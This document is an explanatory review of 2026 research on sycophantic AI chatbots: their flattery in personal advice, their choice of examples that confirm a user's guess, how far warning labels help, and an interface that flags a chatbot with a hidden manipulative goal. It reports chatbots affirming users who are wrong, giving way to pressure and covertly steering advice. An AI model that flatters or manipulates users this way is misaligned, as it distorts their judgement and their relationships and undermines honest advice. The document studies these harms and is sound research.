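Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery in personal advice. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This figure appears to be the average of two gaps in percentage points. The gap was 48 points on general requests for advice and 51 points on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of those posts, and the forum, by definition, in none.

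The figure for general advice includes only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which the median model gave in just 885 of 3,027 cases. The gap therefore shows which way models lean when they take a side.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves on seven-point scales after support than after criticism.

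| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant being ready to apologise, improve the situation or change one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

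In these experiments, a reply that sounded like a close friend affected people's judgement no more than one that sounded like a machine, so filtering out the compliments and warmth would not have removed the effect. A general distrust of AI did not help either. When the researchers said a reply came from an AI, people trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

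Flattery is hard to filter out partly because it can sound like analysis. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" but attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In their comments, participants described the supportive chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one.

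Stanford takes this to mean that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. But a person can notice that a chatbot agrees with them and believe it does so for good reasons, as the man with the self-driving cars did. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, draws the narrower conclusion that users know chatbots flatter them, but do not realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more certain of being morally right.

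The main weakness of the live experiment is its critical chatbot, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation, and cannot show how much of the difference came from each. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have condemned people who had done nothing wrong. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives at least some reason to think the participants' increased confidence was mistaken.

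Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people about interpersonal conflicts, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no less willing to consider the other person's perspective. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, but they reported stronger intentions to follow their chatbot's advice.

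These results suggest that condemnation produced part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two teams measured different things, and people may take a neutral reply as approval, as they often did when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can also mislead users by showing them only evidence that fits what they already think, even if it doesn't praise them or give an opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. GPT-5.1 ran the game, in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot gave them a new example after each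 of the first two guesses.

The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" can see 8-10-12 and feel confirmed, because it fits both rules. The set 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
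| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Instructed to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on examples (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those using one instructed to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically, but given no instructions on choosing examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. There is therefore no sign that praise did more harm than the default chatbot's choice of examples.

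Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly logical user would fall for this. By Bayes' rule, a new example should change the odds between two possible rules as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under rule A / chance of the example under rule B)

Suppose the game uses only even numbers from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 possible sets of three, and in eight of them the numbers go up by two. If the chatbot picked at random from the sets that the true rule allows, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1/8 if the numbers had to go up by two, and 1/1,000 if any even numbers would do. Seeing it would multiply the odds for "go up by two" by 125. A user who had thought the two rules equally likely would now be more than 99% sure that the numbers had to go up by two, which is wrong.

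But if the chatbot picks examples to match the user's guess, it is equally likely to show a set like 8-10-12 under either rule, so the set should not make the user any surer. The user reasons correctly, but from a false belief about how the chatbot chooses its examples. Batista and Griffiths prove that users who hold this belief grow more confident in their first guess, while as a group they get no closer to the truth. Ignoring compliments does not protect users, because the bias is in which examples they see.

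Asking for counterexamples may help a little. People whose chatbot contradicted their guesses found the rule more often than those with the default chatbot, by 8.2 percentage points, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. The advantage of random examples is much clearer. Of the people who saw them, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, but even if all the missing people had failed, about a quarter of the random group would have found the rule. The game is also unusually likely to produce this kind of error, because the true rule was broader than a natural first guess.

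### When a sycophantic chatbot helped

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy need not distort decisions. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included working out a tax bill from simplified tax tables and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

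Although 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

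Another version of the chatbot had instructions to make users feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the narrowing fell to 0.03 standard deviations. Added sycophancy therefore removed almost all of the narrowing but did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the amount of sycophancy they are used to but are misled by anything beyond it. For example, someone whose chatbot usually supports them in 62% of its arguments may treat that as normal and 50% as a warning. If the chatbot becomes more sycophantic without their knowledge, they will mistake the extra support for evidence that they are right. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users.

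This is the strongest evidence that users can discount flattery, but it doesn't show that they do so consciously. The chatbot may also have helped because people learned new facts from it. Choices converged more when its replies contained more facts, and a correct fact about tax brackets is useful whether or not the user discounts the praise around it. The share of supporting arguments also predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. For decisions that depend on personal values, moving towards the middle is not necessarily an improvement.

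### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Where the sycophancy came from | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | Instructions | A chatbot that gave both sides | No overall change of opinion |
| Bo and colleagues | Instructions | A chatbot that corrected mistakes | Worse performance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions | Replies that criticised the user | More certainty of being right, less willingness to make amends |
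| Batista and Griffiths | The default model | Random examples | Fewer people found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | The default model | No chatbot | Choices moved closer together and accuracy rose |

The findings may differ partly because researchers exaggerate sycophancy when they add it through instructions. This can't explain all the differences, because ordinary models harmed participants' judgement in the number game but improved it in the 30 decisions. Cheng and colleagues also checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones do.

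Whether the task has a right answer doesn't explain the disagreement either. Sycophancy did harm in the number game and with the faulty programs, both of which had correct solutions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between tasks with and without a right answer.

The difference in what the studies compared explains more of the disagreement. Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether a sycophantic chatbot is better than no chatbot, while most of the other researchers asked whether it is worse than a less sycophantic source. It can be both. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared more sycophancy with less, they also found that more was worse.

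What the chatbot can add also matters. It can agree with someone's rough guess about a tax bill and still explain the tax brackets. In the number game, it could offer only examples, so a biased choice left the user with no other information. Personal conflicts are probably closer to the number game, because the chatbot has only one person's account. The 30 decisions included moral choices, but most of those involved strangers and small sums of money, so they may be a poor guide to how people take advice about a fight with their sister.

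### Does trust follow reliability or tone?

In short conversations, trust seems to follow agreement more closely than reliability or tone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different sets of instructions and measured how often each version gave the correct final answer when a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong one. An "objective" version, told to judge claims on their merits, was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without extra instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. All versions did about equally well on a knowledge test without this pressure.

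The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On average, participants rated the objective version 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. Although the objective version was instructed to be respectful, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Making the ordinary model more sycophantic did not clearly raise its ratings, possibly because it was already quite agreeable.

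This does not show that people knowingly prefer a less accurate chatbot, because the participants were discussing matters of opinion and never saw how the versions performed under pressure. It is also unclear whether they disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it, because the instructions changed both. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

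In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone separately. People who read a reply that agreed with them trusted the AI's competence and integrity about 6% more than people who read a critical one, and rated the reply's quality 9% higher. A warm tone had no clear effect of its own on these ratings, but it reduced the extra trust in the AI's integrity that came from agreement. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that praise combined with agreement can look insincere.

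People do not always want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points. Some may have noticed that GPT-5.2 gave better help, but the two models differ in many ways.

Some people also know that the chatbot they like best may not give the best advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. Longer use did not make sycophancy less appealing either. Over the three-week study, users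 of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

Better information about results may not be enough to make users' trust match a chatbot's reliability. The students in the debugging experiment could see on screen how well their programs were performing, and they did worse with the agreeing chatbot, but they rated the two chatbots as equally reliable. With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust.

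## Whether warnings, labels and explanations help

Most students in the debugging experiment did not notice that one of their chatbots was endorsing their mistakes. An obvious remedy is to tell users that chatbots can flatter them. A notice can give four kinds of information, each of which could correct a different folk theory.

| What the notice tells the user | Folk theory it could correct |
|---|---|
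| This is an AI | A person is writing the replies |
| It tends to flatter or make mistakes | Praise from a chatbot means the work is good |
| Why it does so | The chatbot has a frank opinion and is hiding it |
| What is doubtful in this particular answer | An answer that sounds sure, or comes with links, is reliable |

People who open a chatbot usually know that it is an AI, so labeling it as one corrects few misconceptions. A general warning about flattery may be new to them, but they still have to work out which praise is undeserved. To know where to look, they need a notice about the particular answer.

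### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people who had been through a real conflict, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. Each person discussed the conflict over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three above the chat throughout the conversation:

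- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery warning:** a notice that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery warning with harms:** the same notice, plus a sentence saying that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effect of each banner in standard deviations (d), compared with no banner. Moral trust covers qualities such as sincerity, and performance trust covers qualities such as reliability.

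| Rating after the conversation | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity of the chatbot | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | No clear change | No clear change | −0.14 |
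| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Belief in being right | −0.05, not significant | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Intent to make amends | +0.03, not significant | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

Even the significant effects are small. If people who saw the flattery warning were randomly paired with people who saw no banner, the person without a banner would have more moral trust in the chatbot in about 55 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect. This assumes an effect of 0.18 and bell-shaped ratings. The corresponding numbers are about 53 for objectivity and 52 for belief in being right.

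The last two numbers are nearly the same, although only one effect is statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the warning changed people's view of the chatbot's objectivity more than their view of themselves.

The results also don't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that they would count a banner as ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a benefit of that size. For belief in being right, the interval runs from −0.19 to +0.03 for the flattery warning and from −0.20 to +0.02 for the banner that mentioned harms. Neither interval rules out a benefit of 0.15, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. The evidence on making amends is firmer, at least for the banner that mentioned harms, whose interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09.

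A large benefit is unlikely, however. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.20 would equal 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In the earlier live experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who talked to a supportive chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to a condemning one. The warning experiment had no neutral or disagreeing chatbot for comparison, so it could not measure what share of the flattery's effect a banner removed.

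Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots can cause in political discussions.

### "This may be inaccurate"

Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether warnings about mistakes have the same weakness as warnings about flattery, but there is little direct evidence. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings of short advisory texts from 52 people, most of them highly educated. Some texts had a disclaimer in small type, bold type or a banner, and others had none. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them.

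One respondent felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. This folk theory is plausible, since people tend to trust a person who admits to being fallible. But a provider can put the same disclaimer under every reply, so users can't tell from it how carefully the chatbot handled a particular question.

The study is too weak to show how common this reaction is. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw the disclaimer banner. Many people in the first group therefore cannot have been answering the question as intended.

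### Warnings do better against persuasion

Warnings have had larger effects in experiments where a chatbot tried to change people's minds about politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of 3,208 Americans a short text before the conversation. It explained that language models can make honest mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

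In one experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. Both models argued against the participant's position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The change was modest even without the warning, so the reduction was only a few points on a 100-point scale. It was about 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 in the other, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). A more specific warning, which also revealed the side the model would take, reduced the change by 3.5 points, but the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

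The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole. This is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust everything would not produce calibrated trust. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned participants still believed a chatbot that told them something accurate and useful.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) separates information about what a system is from information about its purpose. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

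| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the label alone. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who were shown it remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, since 98–99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

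The card with the instructions told people something new. Those who saw it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave early and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. The card disclosed three things at once: the goal, the method and the order to conceal it. The experiment therefore can't show which of them mattered.

### Why it is harder to discount a flatterer

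These experiments count people as protected when they disregard a persuader's arguments and return to their original opinion. People who disregard a flatterer also return to their original opinion, but after a quarrel that opinion is often "I was right". Warning them to doubt the chatbot doesn't give them a reason to doubt themselves, which they need in order to decide to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons. People may judge the chatbot more coolly after a warning but still feel understood by it, and that feeling may be what changes their view of the conflict. The ratings fit this explanation, since no banner made people feel less understood. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on them. Or a warning may make them think they now understand the chatbot, and so make them less careful. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

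Even perfectly logical users may correct too little if a warning is vague. In the number game from the experiment by Batista and Griffiths, a user guesses that the numbers go up by two, while the real rule is that all three are even. If the user thinks the examples are random, seeing 8-10-12 multiplies the odds for the wrong rule by 125. Now suppose a warning convinces the user that each example has a 50% chance of having been chosen to fit the guess:

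chance of 8-10-12 if any even numbers will do = ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/1,000 = 0.063

chance of 8-10-12 if the numbers go up by two = 1/8 = 0.125

The example now multiplies the odds by about 2 instead of 125, which is a great improvement. But if the chatbot chooses every example to fit the guess, the odds should not change at all. After five such examples, a user who began at 1:1 would reach about 31:1 in favour of the wrong rule. A notice that a chatbot "may" agree with people leaves them to guess how often it does so, and a user who guesses too low will still drift towards the wrong rule.

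In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study how long conversations with a sycophantic chatbot can make a user dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. The trade publication PPC Land reports that warning the simulated users did not fully solve the problem. Because simulated users have no emotions, this suggests that emotion is not the only reason warnings can fall short, although real people may respond to them differently.

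### Explaining how a system works

Explaining why chatbots flatter or err could help users more than warning them, because users who understand the cause can predict when the problem will occur. For instance, someone who knows that answers lean towards the wording of the question can word it neutrally. But experiments on an older and much simpler program suggest that explanations help some users and unsettle others.

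Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied the E-meter. People wrote about an emotional experience, and a gauge showed how positive or negative the program judged the text to be. A more transparent version also coloured each word it recognised, green for positive and orange or red for negative. This revealed nearly everything about how the program worked, because it calculated its rating by adding up the weights of individual words.

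The colours helped people who had no theory of how the E-meter worked, and reassured people whose rating had surprised them. People who already had a theory tended to fixate on the words the program had misread, and lost confidence in it. A chatbot user who believes that every answer comes from a web search might react similarly on learning that some don't.

Losing confidence is not necessarily bad. The E-meter's model explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's moods, and its predictions were off by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the people whose theory did not hold up may have come to understand better how unreliable the program was. Springer and Whittaker explain how accurate people thought the E-meter was, not whether their trust matched its actual accuracy.

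In a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 100 people try both versions. Participants expected the one with coloured words to work better, but no longer thought so after using it. Some found the constant feedback distracting. The researchers propose that a program begin with simple feedback that hides possible errors, so that users can form a working theory, and offer the details later.

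Chatbots could also explain themselves in steps, as long as they do not hide errors at the start. E-meter users knew how they felt, so they could tell when the gauge was wrong. A chatbot user who asks about an unfamiliar subject cannot check the answer this way, and hiding errors in early conversations would build the trust that later warnings are supposed to correct. A chatbot could instead begin with a short note on what is doubtful and keep the longer explanation for people who want it.

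Teaching people about AI in advance does not reliably help either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), a brief lesson did not reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. The short text that Orchinik and Rand used did succeed, but on a different task. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to change their vote can resist all of its arguments, while someone who wants help with a problem has to reject the wrong answers and keep the right ones, and general knowledge about chatbots does not show which are which.

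Explanations can also please people without informing them. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which animations that only simulated transparency made users overconfident in a system, even when it made errors. They also cite research in which fake controls made people more satisfied with a news feed. Chatbot users preferred refusals that came with a reason, although the researchers had made the reasons up. Even true hints, like those in the 2016 version of Facebook's feed, can lead to wrong theories. A test of an explanation should therefore measure whether people make better predictions or decisions after reading it, as well as whether they like it.

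### Flagging the doubtful passage

A notice attached to a particular reply avoids some of these problems, because the user doesn't have to work out when a general warning applies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that flags manipulation during a conversation. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might nudge them towards risky investments.

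After the chatbot's third reply, users in the test group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a small tag below it showing the kind of pressure, such as emotional or social. When users clicked on the reply, the manipulative phrase was highlighted, and they saw an explanation of how it might influence them and what goal it might serve. A summary kept a count of the manipulation across the whole conversation.

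People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with it, a 78% reduction (d = 0.50). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person without the interface would have moved further about 64 times in 100. Users of the interface also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and its advice as more biased.

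This is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but several features of the design may have inflated it:

- **The flags came from the chatbot itself.** Before each reply, it had to choose a tactic and a goal, and the interface displayed that choice. A real product would have to detect manipulation from the text. When the researchers tried this on 100 replies, two of them agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An automatic classifier hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11).
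- **The chatbot retreated.** It had instructions to back off when users resisted, so people who pushed back after seeing a flag may have faced milder manipulation from then on.
- **Everything came together.** No group saw only the opening notice. Since a short general warning halved persuasion in the political experiments, it is unclear how much the individual flags added.

Twelve people interviewed about a prototype noticed the tags under the messages but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, much as other chatbot users rarely opened citations. They also had little interest in reading about manipulation when it was obvious. The final version therefore showed a single compulsory notice and left the rest for users to open.

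Flags changed people's beliefs more than their messages. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the people who had the interface and found no resistance in 40.5%. Users disputed the chatbot's statements in 28.4% of messages, asked for a more balanced view or for alternatives in only 5.5%, and challenged its motives in 4.6%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, but they may have been more open to the idea from the start.

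The researchers also see a danger in such an interface, which they call a "protective honeypot". Users might feel safe because something is watching over them, and stay in a conversation they ought to leave.

This interface could flag flattery, among other tactics, but the chatbot used flattery to push a hidden goal. The experiment does not show whether flags would help against a chatbot that simply agrees with its user. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) argues that it is important to identify harmful sycophancy as it occurs because users are unlikely to notice it. Sycophancy may be even harder to detect than manipulation was, because praise is flattery only if the work does not deserve it, so the interface would have to judge the work.

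Some signals would not need such a judgement. When Maya asks whether she was right to cancel her brother's birthday dinner, a note beside the reply could say that the chatbot has heard only her side, and offer a description of how Tom might see the same events. The note would be accurate whether or not she was right. Unlike a banner about AI, it would also give her a reason to doubt her own account. An experiment would need to test whether people would read the note or change their minds.

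### What the law requires

Much of the law on chatbot transparency is about telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, the only information that made no measurable difference in the experiments. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires chatbot providers to make sure users have this information. Their AI label followed the EU's design.

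California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human.

New York's Senate Bill S9051B, from the 2025–2026 session, would instead prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the California and New York bills as part of a move towards warning labels, but the experiments on labels can't show whether a ban on features would work.

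AI labels may still be useful despite these results. Participants in both experiments were typing to what was obviously a chatbot. A label may matter more on the phone, as with the hair salon employee who took Google's Duplex for a person, or in a feed where readers cannot tell who wrote a post. People may also have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, regardless of how knowing affects their opinions. The experiments show only that lawmakers should not expect such a label to protect people from flattery or persuasion.

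Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators look to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to label political adverts and name their sponsors. Those rules do not cover chatbots. A similar duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose and instructions would fit the evidence on persuasion better than Article 50 does. However, its effect might fade as people got used to the notices, and it would depend on companies telling the truth.

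Disclosing intent would work less well for flattery. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to promote a policy has an intention to disclose, but a company whose model learned to flatter through preference training could truthfully say it never told the model to flatter anyone. In April 2025, ChatGPT's system prompt did contain the line about matching the user's vibe, but publishing it would have led users to blame the wrong cause for the flattery.

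### What companies publish about intended behaviour

Some companies publish guidelines on how their models should behave. These can correct a folk theory about intent, such as the belief that the company wants its chatbot to flatter people. They are much less useful for predicting what the chatbot will do. For example, OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users.

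A user who had read the guidelines might therefore have trusted the praise more than one who had not. Guidelines are more useful to people who can test a model against them, because outsiders can then hold the company to them. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy: Impacts, Harms & Questions* lists limited transparency by leading developers as one reason researchers still know too little about the causes and effects of sycophancy. Users and researchers would learn more from test results for each new version than from a statement of intent.

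Similarly, Cheng and colleagues want regulation, which could include auditing models for sycophancy before the public can use them, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### Warn the user or change the model?

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how models behave, because warnings may give a false sense of protection. They suggest that a chatbot could offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think through a situation before it takes their side. The case for this is fairly strong for personal conflicts. A change to the model doesn't require users to notice anything, so it also reaches people who ignore banners.

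But in the same experiment, people who saw the flattery warning were less likely to want to use the chatbot again for similar questions (d = −0.15). If they acted on this, they would have fewer flattering conversations, even if each one influenced them as much as before. However, the researchers measured only people's intentions, right after a single conversation, and people who saw the warning still felt just as well understood by the chatbot. In an earlier study, Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three kinds of chatbot, and feeling understood was one of the main reasons people gave for choosing a sycophantic one.

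A warning that drives people away from a useful chatbot also has a downside. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made more accurate decisions with an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot than without one. A warning that stopped people from asking about their tax bill would leave them worse off, but one that stopped them from asking who was right in a family argument might not.

Developers might resist making their models less agreeable if users reward agreement. The evidence on this is mixed. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study trusted the objective chatbot less than the ordinary one, but Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that market forces or users' choices push companies towards more harmful sycophancy. Changing the model is not simple either. Instructions against flattery have had erratic results, and a chatbot that contradicts people who are right would be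 no improvement.

The two approaches can also work together. When a chatbot asks Maya what Tom would say about the money, it is both changing its behaviour and telling her that its answer lacks Tom's view.
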